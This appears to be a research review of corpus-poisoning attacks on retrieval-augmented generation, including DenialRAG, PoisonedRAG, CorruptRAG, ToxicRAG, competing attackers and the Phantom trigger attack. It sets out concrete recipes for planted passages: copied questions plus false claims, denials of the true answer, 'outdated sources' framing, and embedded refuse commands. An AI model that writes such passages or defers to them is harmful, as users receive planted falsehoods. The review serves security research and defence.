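# Poisoning Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Planted Documents, Triggers and Attacks on Knowledge Graphs

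## How retrieval-augmented generation works and who can write to it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives relevant passages from an external collection of documents, the corpus, before it answers a question. On its own, a model can state only what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), and changing that knowledge requires retraining. With RAG, the operator can replace a document, and the next answer can draw on the new version. Web search assistants use RAG, as do many customer-support bots and company assistants that answer from policies or records.

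Anyone who can add or edit a document can influence the answers without touching the model. Doing this to get the answers they want is called corpus poisoning. Some attackers target a single question, and others plant text that takes effect only when a particular word appears. Newer research covers systems that first convert their documents into a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which entities are nodes and relations are edges.

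### One question, start to finish

The worked example in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) is the question of how many episodes the fourth season of the television drama *Chicago Fire* has. The right answer is 23.

Long before anyone asks, the operator's software cuts the documents into passages of perhaps a paragraph each. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding: a vector that represents the text, so that similar texts have similar vectors. The software stores these vectors in an index. When the question arrives, an encoder embeds it too, and a component called the retriever scores every passage against it. The usual score is the inner product of the two vectors,

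sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p),

where E_q and E_p are the encoders for questions and passages. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores (the top k), the software places them in the prompt beside the question, and the language model, here called the generator, writes the answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues put the whole process in one line:

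a = G(q, R_k(q, K)).

Here q is the question, K the corpus, R_k(q, K) the k passages the retriever picks from K, G the generator, and a the answer. An attacker who poisons the corpus directly changes only K.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the ranking. In this example, the question has the invented vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.1).

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
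| Planted: season 4 has 24 episodes | (0.9, 0.5, 0.0) | 1.01 |
| Genuine episode list for season 4 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.93 |
| Cast of the series | (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.70 |
| Season 4 of a different series | (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.62 |
| History of Chicago's fire service | (0.5, 0.0, 0.6) | 0.51 |

Without the planted passage and with k = 2, the generator receives the episode list and the cast page, and has no reason to answer anything but 23. Once the attacker adds the planted passage, the cast page drops out and the generator receives two passages that contradict each other. With k = 1 it receives only the false one. Nothing in this step bears on truth. The score measures closeness to the question, and a false passage on the right subject can be just as close as a true one. (In this example the planted vector and the genuine one point in almost the same direction. The planted one wins mostly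 because it is longer, and an inner product rewards length as well as direction.)

So the attacker has two separate problems: the passage must reach the top k, and the generator must then follow it.

### Where the research began

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, worked on the first problem alone. Their targets were dense retrievers, the kind just described, which compare embeddings. They looked for a passage a that maximises the average similarity to a whole set Q of training questions,

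(1/|Q|) · Σ E_q(q_i) · E_p(a),

in the hope that it would also rank highly for questions they had never seen. The search starts from an ordinary passage and changes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the retriever's gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the average most. To make several passages, they grouped similar questions and optimised one passage for each group.

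Contriever is a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. A single passage planted among 2.6 million reached its top 20 results for 84.2% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, and ten passages raised that to 98.1%. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were more resistant. For one version of DPR, a widely used example, one planted passage reached the top 20 for none of the questions, and fifty raised that to 18.8%. With 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the corpus, every dense retriever in that comparison returned a planted passage for at least half the questions. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions also worked in a collection of financial documents, where they reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions.

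Passages built for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related one and never on one from a different family. BM25, an older method that matches words instead of embeddings, returned none of them. The attack therefore needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see the retriever's parameters. It also produces unnatural text that simple filters can catch. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a line of misinformation at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest, the success rates fell to 11.7% for one passage and 59.6% for ten, which is high for text that must also carry a message. All these rates measure retrieval only, because no language model answered anything in the experiments.

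### What an attacker can write, see and want

The weakest attackers in this range can add only one short document, which Zhurekbay and colleagues limit to 100 words. They reason that a real adversary may be able to edit one public paragraph or one entry in an internal knowledge base, but not coordinate many edits. Other researchers allow several documents. One setting of PoisonedRAG, a much-copied attack on chosen questions, uses five paraphrases of the same false claim, which makes it more likely that some are retrieved and lets them fill more of the top k results.

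An attacker who can edit an existing document need only change a figure, because the passage may already rank well for the question and already has whatever credibility its source has. Write access to the index itself is more powerful, since someone who can alter stored vectors can make any text rank for any question, regardless of its wording. But that requires access to the operator's own systems, and an attacker with such access has other options.

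A black-box attacker, unlike a white-box one, cannot see the parameters of the retriever or the generator. Zhurekbay and colleagues restrict their attacker further, with no knowledge of the system prompt, the rest of the corpus or any defence in place, and no chance to test questions on the system. But their attacker does know the exact target question and its correct answer. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because real users can phrase the same question in many ways.

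*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on a fixed list of questions known in advance from attacks that aim for an overall effect across unknown future questions. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 deal with the second kind, compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers. These proportions are rough because the 31 include attempts to extract private documents, and the survey's 135 works were selected from 552 eligible ones. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to suggest that most published defences have been tested only against attackers who know the questions in advance.

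The goals differ too. Most of the work on poisoning assumes that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as 24. A saboteur might settle for any wrong answer. Others want a refusal, and plant text that leads the generator to decline a legitimate question. Xu and colleagues class this last goal as an attack on availability, while the first two attack integrity. It creates an awkward problem for defenders. A system that abstains whenever its sources conflict will resist a planted falsehood, and will also let anyone silence it on a topic by planting a contradiction. (Attackers who want to read a private corpus belong to another literature. They mostly work by asking questions, so they need no write access.)

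### What counts as success

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack succeeds. Zhurekbay and colleagues write it as ASR = S_u / N, where N is the number of targeted questions and S_u is the number for which the attacker's answer appears verbatim anywhere in the response. This strict substring matching is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it. Alternatively, a person or a second language model can judge whether the response asserts the attacker's answer, or a researcher can count every wrong answer as a success.

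These choices give different figures for identical outputs. Suppose ten users ask about *Chicago Fire* in ten wordings, and the attacker has targeted each wording with the answer 24.

| Response | Number of users | Contains "24" | Asserts 24 | Gives a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 episodes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 23 episodes; one source wrongly gives 24 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two dozen episodes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
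| 22 episodes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The sources do not settle it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ASR** | **10** | **60%** | **50%** | **70%** |

The refusal rate, the share of questions that the system declines to answer, is 10% in every column. Counting everything except a correct answer as a success would give a success rate of 80%.

Substring matching produces both false negatives and false positives. It misses "two dozen", and it counts the second row as a successful attack even though the system corrected the falsehood. A careless implementation would also match the 24 in 2024. False positives matter particularly for DenialRAG, because its planted passage names both the true and the false answer and argues for the false one. A generator that describes the dispute but gives the true answer will often mention both, and the metric then counts the attack as a success. It is unclear how often this happened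 in the experiments, but it can only have raised the reported success rates.

Zhurekbay and colleagues calculated ASR only on questions that the system answered correctly before they planted anything, 100 for each dataset. This is sensible because it avoids crediting the attacker with the system's ordinary mistakes, but it fixes clean accuracy (accuracy with no poison present) on the targeted questions at 100% and gives no information about questions that the attacker did not target. With 100 questions, an ASR near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, so a gap of a few points between two attacks on one dataset is weak evidence that either is better.

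Zhong and colleagues report a 98.1% success rate for Contriever, but they define success differently again. They count a success when a planted passage reaches the top 20, regardless of what a generator might do with it.

### Neighbouring attacks

In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to drop its task and do something else. An ordinary poisoned passage presents a false statement as evidence and contains no instruction. The generator answers from that evidence, as designed. A filter that looks for commands will therefore miss a false encyclopedia entry. In practice the two attacks overlap, because a planted document can also carry a command, and researchers do not all draw the line in the same place. Zhurekbay and colleagues distinguish corpus poisoning from prompt injection in their background section but include an attack adapted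 from the injection literature among the poisoning attacks they compare.

Training-data poisoning changes a model's parameters by changing the examples it learns from, while corpus poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged. This difference matters most at clean-up. An operator can remove the cause of corpus poisoning by deleting the planted document and its index entry, but deleting poisoned training data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

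A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the question contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or pattern. The attacker can put it in different parts of the system, and Xu and colleagues list examples of the two main placements. BadRAG plants passages that rank highly only for questions containing the trigger, while TrojanRAG builds the association with the trigger into a compromised retriever. Zhurekbay and colleagues set trigger attacks aside, arguing that the attacker must control words in the user's question. That is true of an odd string that nobody types by accident, but less convincing for BadRAG, because users may well type its natural triggers themselves.

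### How a planted document gets in

The operator of a RAG system controls the retriever, the generator and the system prompt, but rarely controls every source that feeds the corpus. Zhurekbay and colleagues mention public sources (wiki edits and indexed web pages) and private ones (company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports).

Each route requires something different from the attacker. Anyone can edit a public wiki, and although other editors can undo the change, the falsehood needs to survive only until the operator's software copies the page. If the operator rarely refreshes the corpus, a false sentence can stay in it long after the wiki has removed it. Attackers who publish on their own web page face no editors, but they have to use search engine optimisation to get the page to rank. Changing shared company documents requires an account, so the likely attackers are insiders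 and people with stolen logins, and the text they plant carries the company's authority. With a third-party feed, the operator imports the supplier's records in bulk, so anyone who can write to the supplier's data can write to the corpus.

Researchers have studied attacks at this stage far more than defences. Xu and colleagues count 64 attack papers, 42 of which describe attacks that begin by planting something before retrieval. They also count 56 defence papers, 4 of which propose defences that work mainly at this stage, by checking provenance (the record of where a document came from) or otherwise guarding the corpus.

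### Two cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented public case needed only one page on the open web. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at competitive hot-dog eating. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's search tools were repeating the ranking as fact. He had also written a page about made-up traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, named two of the made-up officers.

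Germain's experiment shows that publishing a web page can get a false claim into these tools' answers, but not that one page can overturn a well-attested fact. No other page on the web ranked journalists by hot dogs, so his had no rival in the top k, and no model had learned anything in training that might contradict it. Germain expects these tools to do well on common knowledge, where many sources agree. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page claiming the title for herself, the assistant she tried to fool kept naming Germain. He guesses that his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, and that this helped it rank even though the BBC article called it false.

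Germain also found commercial versions of the trick, including reviews of a medical product based on a fake study a company had put online. Google and OpenAI told him they knew of the problem and were working on it. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate generated answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, though Google says the new wording clarifies rules it already enforced.

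The second case became widely known in 2026, but the planting took place in 2024. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, described it in online posts and then uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing the condition as intriguing and relatively rare, Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and Perplexity, an AI search service, was putting its prevalence at one person in 90,000. The fake studies were full of obvious jokes, including thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy, but a peer-reviewed article still cited one of the studies, and the journal retracted the article only after *Nature* got in touch.

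This case is weaker evidence about RAG than Germain's. The chatbots may have fetched the posts and preprints when users asked, or the models may have absorbed them in training, which would make it training-data poisoning. A gap of a few weeks is short for a training cycle, which suggests live retrieval, but the Hindustan Times column favours training as the explanation. About a month after *Nature* published its account in April 2026, ChatGPT told the columnist that it did not recognise the term, which is consistent with either explanation.

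## Planted passages that change the answer to a chosen question

Zhong and colleagues got planted text into the search results, but most of that text carried no message. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, went after the answer itself. Their attacker picks a question and a wrong answer in advance, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI, and plants passages that lead the system to give that answer. With M target questions, the attacker wants the set of planted passages Γ that maximises

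(1/M) · Σ 1[G(q_i, R_k(q_i, K ∪ Γ)) = y_i].

Here q_i is a target question, y_i is the wrong answer chosen for it, K ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted passages added, and the bracket equals 1 when the system answers y_i and 0 otherwise. The objective is to maximise the attack success rate (ASR). An attacker who cannot read the corpus or see inside the generator cannot solve this directly, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that each passage should meet.

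### Two conditions and two halves

The retrieval condition requires the planted passage to rank in the top k results. The generation condition requires the generator to give the attacker's answer when that passage is its only context. This second condition is a proxy, because the attacker needs the same answer when true passages are retrieved too. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage that produces the attacker's answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

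The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a passage that only repeats the question contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage P by placing two pieces of text one after the other, written P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the passage retrieved and I carries the false claim.

The attacker first has a language model write I, a text of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer. The attacker then asks a model the target question with only I as context. If the model gives any other answer, the attacker generates a new text, up to 50 times. On average, this took between one and three attempts.

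How the attacker makes S depends on access. In the black-box version, S is a copy of the question. In the white-box version, the attacker can see the retriever's parameters and looks for

S = argmax over S′ of E_q(q) · E_p(S′ ⊕ I),

which means the opening text that brings the whole passage closest to the question. The search starts from the question and swaps tokens using the retriever's gradients, much as Zhong and colleagues did, and takes about 26 seconds per passage.

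Zou and colleagues also tried each half alone. On Natural Questions, copies of the question filled the top five results and produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false claim without the question succeeded 69% of the time, held back by retrieval, since only about half of the planted passages reached the top five. Together the two halves reached 97%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require joining two facts, the false claim alone already reached 100%, so the copied question added nothing. (HotpotQA questions tend to be full of names, and any text that answers one will probably repeat them.)

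### What the original figures measured

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with corpora of 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO, a collection of web passages. For each question, Zou and colleagues planted five passages and set the retriever to return five. They scored the responses by substring matching. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, its lowest success rate was 88%. The attack also succeeded in a larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, with rates of 95%, 100% and 94%.

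White-box access helped the attacker surprisingly little. It raised the success rate in many cases, but lowered it from 91% to 74% with one LLaMA-2 model on MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues suspect that the token swaps slightly damage the passage's meaning, and that a plainly worded question at the top may itself make the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer. The attack was less successful against an agent that searches in several steps, with black-box success rates of 72%, 58% and 52%. The agent writes its own search queries, which may not match the question the attacker copied into the passage.

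These rates are less alarming than they look, because they mostly show what a model does when nearly all its evidence is false. With five passages planted for each question and five retrieved, 96% of what the generator read on Natural Questions was poisoned. The success rate fell when the retriever returned more than five passages, which let true ones back in, and when the attacker planted fewer than five. Reaching the reported rates therefore requires an attacker who can place five coordinated documents for every question.

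### One passage among true ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the top five results for 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages. Five planted passages would outnumber these, but a single one may face two or three that contradict it. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one passage per question, its black-box version still succeeded on 52% to 69% of the Natural Questions set, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. That passage simply asserts the false answer, and later attacks try to make a single passage work on more questions.

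*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called AuthChain, starting with an example where simply asserting the false answer fails. The true answer is Kosovo, and the planted passage says Nagorno-Karabakh. Several retrieved passages mention Kosovo, the model learned the answer in training, and a question pasted on top of the planted text makes it look odd. AuthChain tries to address all three problems. A language model extracts the kind of answer the question calls for, the entities it names and how they relate. Another call writes a text that gives the false answer, and a checking step sends it back for revision until it covers every entity and relation. Because the resulting text, which Chang and colleagues call a chain of evidence, covers the whole question, it can compete with true passages that each cover only part of it. Finally, the model adds an endorsement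 from a suitable institution and a recent date to outweigh what the generator learned in training.

Across six models, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. These rates were 22 to 37 percentage points higher than those of PoisonedRAG with one passage. AuthChain's text was also more natural, with an average perplexity of 33, compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG. Perplexity is lower when a language model can predict the text more accurately.

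CorruptRAG, by Zhang and colleagues, is much simpler. Its passage contains a copy of the question, a warning that many outdated sources give the correct answer, and an assertion that the latest data support the wrong one, in that order. The AS variant uses a fixed template, but a template aimed at "What century do we live in?" does not change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In the AK variant, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to make the falsehood affect related questions too. Across four GPT models and three datasets, both variants succeeded on between 84% and 98% of questions. On Natural Questions, moving the copied question to the end cut the AS variant's success rate from 97% to 78%, and putting the assertion before the warning cut it to 88%.

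Outnumbering the planted passage with correct ones does not reliably stop the attack either. When Zhang and colleagues expanded the context with correct knowledge, the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one passage fell from 69% to 14%, but that of the AS variant fell only from 97% to 80%. This fits the variant's design, because its passage calls the other sources outdated, a claim that can apply to any number of them.

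*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds what CorruptRAG leaves out, an explanation of why the true answer is supposedly wrong. In its example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The true answer is Greg Wise, and the attacker wants Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. The planted passage says that earlier cast lists credited Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error and several film archives now agree on Grant. By default, the attacker asks a language model for a passage of up to 220 words with 15 supporting institutions. The same model then answers the question from the draft alone and, if the answer does not name Grant, rewrites the draft, up to twice. This check applies PoisonedRAG's generation condition to a longer text.

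### The extra episode of *Chicago Fire*

DenialRAG, published a month before ToxicRAG, is a similar attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues contrast it with earlier attacks that left out the correct answer to avoid making the model more likely to give it. That description fits PoisonedRAG but fits CorruptRAG less well, since CorruptRAG also names the correct answer in order to dismiss it. DenialRAG adds a specific reason why other sources might have got the answer wrong.

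In their example, the attacker wants the system to say that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes instead of 23. A first call to a language model extracts the kind of answer wanted (an episode count) and the terms the question contains (the series, the season, the episodes). A second call writes at most 100 words in the style of an encyclopedia, in four parts:

- The opening states that the season has 24 episodes and gives its broadcast dates.
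- The next sentence works in the terms from the question, which helps retrieval.
- The denial says that 23 is a common mistake, made by summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.
- The close credits the figure of 24 to network and production records.

A simple check confirms that the text contains 24 and rejects 23, and the attacker puts a copy of the question on top.

Suppose the retriever returns this passage together with a genuine episode list that gives the total as 23. The list would ordinarily be evidence against the planted passage, but the passage already includes a warning that some sources give 23, with a harmless reason for the difference. The correct total therefore looks like an example of that mistake. The invented detail about the finale is hard to check from the list alone, and details like it do cause episode counts to differ.

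Zhurekbay and colleagues removed or changed parts of the passage one at a time, on four models, to find out which ones matter. Without the denial, the average success rate on Natural Questions fell from 79.0% to 58.5%. It fell by 12.6 points on HotpotQA and 18.2 on MS-MARCO, for an average drop of 17.1 points across the three datasets. Moving the denial to the last sentence lowered the success rate by about 12 points, leaving out the question's terms by about 10, and denying the correct answer without naming it by about 9. Cutting the denial to a single sentence lowered it by under 5. Most of the effect therefore comes from naming the true answer early and rejecting it, and the elaborate backstory contributes less than one would guess from reading the passage.

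Part of the 17.1 points may come from the scoring, since substring matching also counts a response as a success if it mentions 24 only to reject it. Without the denial, a generator that relies on the genuine list is more likely to answer 23 without mentioning 24. The full passage therefore probably produces more of these false successes than the stripped one. How many more is unknown, but it would take a great many to account for the whole gap.

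Adding more true passages did not weaken the attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues always kept the planted passage in the context and varied the total number of passages from 1 to 20. Success stayed between 87% and 93% on Mistral-7B and between 83% and 90% on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The planted passage's position among five passages made no consistent difference. Since the generator was guaranteed to see the planted passage, these tests do not measure whether it would be retrieved in the top k. They do give a rough idea of the noise, since the same model, dataset and context size gave 89% success in the test of passage count and 93% to 95% in the test of position.

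### Five attacks on eight models

In the DenialRAG study, Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks on eight models without defences, using one planted document per question, 100 questions per dataset and five retrieved passages. "Direct injection" is a baseline in which the planted document contains an instruction to give a particular answer instead of false evidence. CorruptRAG was tested in its AK variant. The table gives the average ASR over the three datasets, calculated from the published figures.

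| Generator | PoisonedRAG, one passage | AuthChain | Direct injection | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
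| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

No attack is the most effective on every model. DenialRAG leads clearly only on Mistral-7B, the smallest model in the group. On GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG's update framing reached 76% on Natural Questions, 91% on HotpotQA and 69% on MS-MARCO, and no other attack passed 57% on any of the three. On GPT-5.2, direct injection reached 92%, 99% and 91% on the same datasets. Gaps of that size are much larger than chance would explain, but on GPT-4o, AuthChain and DenialRAG perform about equally well.

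Newer models are not reliably safer. All five attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the success rate of direct injection fell by 39 points, but CorruptRAG's fell by less than 6. An operator who tested GPT-5.5 only against DenialRAG would measure a 40% success rate and miss another attack that succeeds almost twice as often.

Zhurekbay and colleagues divide the models into a cheaper group (the first four rows) and a frontier group (the last four). From the cheaper group to the frontier group, DenialRAG's average falls by about 30 points and CorruptRAG's by about 12. Their explanation is that a stronger model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but not a claim that the facts have changed since then. This is plausible, and it would be bad news, because deferring to newer information is one of the main reasons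 to use retrieval. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of claiming that the facts have changed. DenialRAG also blames earlier sources, and its *Chicago Fire* passage ends by appealing to updated records, so the two attacks differ by degree, as well as in length and style. A cleaner test would keep one passage fixed and change only whether it calls the true answer mistaken or out of date.

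### Why the rates differ so much between papers

Two of these studies tested CorruptRAG's AK variant under the same name, on some of the same models and with the same number of passages, but their results differ widely. On GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 85%, 89% and 88% on the three datasets, while Zhurekbay and colleagues report 44%, 57% and 36%. CorruptRAG also beat direct injection on every model and dataset in the first study, but lost to it on all three datasets with GPT-4o-mini in the second.

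One known difference is that Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, the clean system got 17% to 30% of the target questions wrong, and attacks presumably succeed more easily on such questions. This filter cannot explain the whole gap, though. Even if the attack had automatically succeeded on a third of the questions in the earlier study, and on 44% of the others, the total would be about 63%, still far from 85%. The wrong answers, the wording of the system prompt and the rewritten passages could each account for some of the rest, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without details of the set-up.

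Scoring adds a smaller uncertainty. Zou and colleagues read a set of responses and compared their judgements with substring matching. The two usually agreed to within a few percentage points, and the largest gap was eight points, where matching gave 96% and the human readers 88%. This supports using substring matching for PoisonedRAG, but is weaker evidence for using it with DenialRAG or CorruptRAG, whose passages name both answers.

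ToxicRAG's results need the most caution. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO, across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each response adopted the false claim, which avoids the problem with substring matching. ToxicRAG had the highest rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 11 points, and tied for the highest in the other.

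But they did not search the full corpora. For Natural Questions they indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added one planted passage for each of the 100 target questions, so nearly half the index was planted. On average 47% of the top five results were planted, about what random selection would give, and many of these must have been aimed at other questions. MS-MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, is the most realistic of the three tests, and there the advantage over the best rival shrank to between 0 and 4 points. Retrieval also began to limit the attack there, since no planted ToxicRAG passage reached the top five for a third of the questions. The attack succeeded on about 62% of questions, close to the 66% for which a planted passage did reach the top five, so the story seems to work on these small models nearly every time it is retrieved.

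Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from a single run, that the attacks may have faced different samples of questions, and that they did not match the lengths of the passages. These limitations could greatly affect the comparison. With LLaMA-3-8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG scored 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of different retrievers, under nominally the same settings. That 17-point difference is larger than any of its leads over the other attacks. It is reasonable to conclude that an invented history can mislead small models, but not that it does so better than AuthChain or CorruptRAG.

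### Several attackers, one question

Every experiment described so far has one attacker. The questions most worth poisoning, such as which games console is better or what a candidate thinks about abortion, will attract several attackers who each want a different answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set seven published attacks against one another. In each round of their simulation, they pick a question and at least two attackers, give each attacker a different wrong answer, and let them all plant their passages. Some wrong answers are easier to get the system to give than others, so they repeat the round until every attacker has been assigned every answer.

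To rank the attacks, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from head-to-head contests. Attack i has a strength θ_i, and its probability of beating attack j is

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j).

After each round, the winners' strengths go up and the losers' go down, with larger changes when the result is a surprise. The simulation stops when the ranking has settled.

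| Attack | ASR alone | ASR with rivals | Strength θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% | −0.56 |

The average success rate has to fall when attacks compete, because rivals promoting different answers can rarely all win. How unevenly it falls is more informative. The success rates of GASLITE, which tunes its text closely to the retriever, and white-box PoisonedRAG differ by three points when each acts alone. In competition the gap is 45 points, and their fitted strengths imply that GASLITE would win about 83% of contests between the two. AdvDecoding trails black-box PoisonedRAG by 25 points when each acts alone but beats it head to head, though their fitted strengths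 imply a nearly even contest.

Most of this happens in the retriever. It returns only the top k passages, so a planted passage that would outrank ordinary text can lose its place to one that a rival has optimised harder. Black-box PoisonedRAG got nearly all its passages retrieved when it was the only attack, but only about a tenth when it competed with others, while GASLITE lost almost none. White-box access therefore matters more in competition than it did in the original PoisonedRAG tests, where it made little difference. The passages' content also matters. GASLITE still won when Chen and colleagues put one passage from each attack directly into the context, bypassing retrieval.

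Timing can also matter. ContentPoison succeeded 36% of the time alone and 10% of the time when its passages were planted at the same time as those of CorpusPoison, an attack based on Zhong and colleagues' method. It never succeeded when its passages were planted first, but it succeeded 40% of the time when they were planted second and the attacker could read CorpusPoison's passages. In the hot-dog contest between two journalists, the later page did not displace the earlier one, but other sites had had time to repeat the first claim.

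None of the four persuasive single-document attacks was included in these contests, and it is hard to guess how they would do. DenialRAG's passage gives a reason to dismiss 23 but none to dismiss a rival's 22. CorruptRAG's claim that older sources are out of date is much less persuasive if two passages both claim to have the latest data. Competition between attackers offers little protection to the person asking. In contests with two, three and four attackers, GASLITE still got its own wrong answer into more than 80% of responses.

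## Planted passages that act only when a trigger appears

An attacker who plants a passage for a chosen question has to know the question in advance. That is feasible for a question about how many episodes *Chicago Fire* has, but someone who wants to damage a brand cannot list everything people will ask about it. In a trigger attack, the attacker instead picks a word or phrase as the trigger and plants a passage that the retriever should return only for questions containing that trigger. Unlike backdoors created by training, this attack leaves the retriever and the generator unchanged.

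Requiring a trigger also makes the attack harder to notice. An operator who tests the system will see normal answers unless a test question happens to contain the trigger.

### How Phantom ties a passage to a word

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, assume that the attacker can get one document into the files a RAG assistant searches, for example by emailing it to the user. The attacker does not need to know what else is in the collection. The trigger is a name that people will type anyway, such as Netflix or LeBron James. The planted passage has three parts:

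P = S_ret ⊕ S_gen ⊕ S_cmd.

S_ret gets the passage retrieved when the trigger appears. S_cmd is a plain-language command to the generator, for example to refuse the question. S_gen is an optimised string that makes the generator more likely to follow the command, and the attacker can omit it for models that follow the command without it. The passage has to be short enough for the retriever to return in one piece. Because the passage contains a command, Phantom is a prompt injection attack as well as corpus poisoning.

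The obvious way to write S_ret is to repeat the trigger many times. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this with three triggers, and the passage never reached the top five. A dense retriever compares overall meaning, and a text that consists of the word "Xbox" over and over is not much like a real question about an Xbox. They therefore took n ordinary questions without the trigger, made a copy of each with the trigger t added, and looked for the passage that minimises

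L = (1/n) · Σ [sim(q_i, P) − sim(q_i ⊕ t, P)].

The loss falls when the passage becomes less similar to the ordinary questions or more similar to the copies with the trigger. If similarity is an inner product, the formula simplifies to

L = −E_p(P) · Δ, with Δ = (1/n) · Σ [E_q(q_i ⊕ t) − E_q(q_i)].

Δ is the average shift in a question's embedding when someone adds the trigger. The attacker looks for text whose embedding points as far as possible in that direction, whatever the rest of the question is about.

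The search swaps tokens using the retriever's gradients, as Zhong and colleagues did, but it starts from a row of placeholder tokens and goes through the positions in order, in repeated rounds. With Xbox as the trigger, results stopped improving after eight rounds. The length of S_ret mattered more. With 32 tokens, the passage missed the top five for 82% of the questions that contained the trigger, compared with 4% for 128 tokens and none for 256. The loss has no term for readability, so the result need not resemble prose.

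Suppose the retriever returns five passages, and the fifth-ranked genuine passage scores 0.70 whether or not the question contains the trigger. The scores below are invented.

| Planted passage | Score with trigger | Score without | Loss | Retrieved with trigger | Retrieved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.41 | −0.41 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.68 | 0.15 | −0.53 | No | No |
| C | 0.95 | 0.72 | −0.23 | Yes | Yes |

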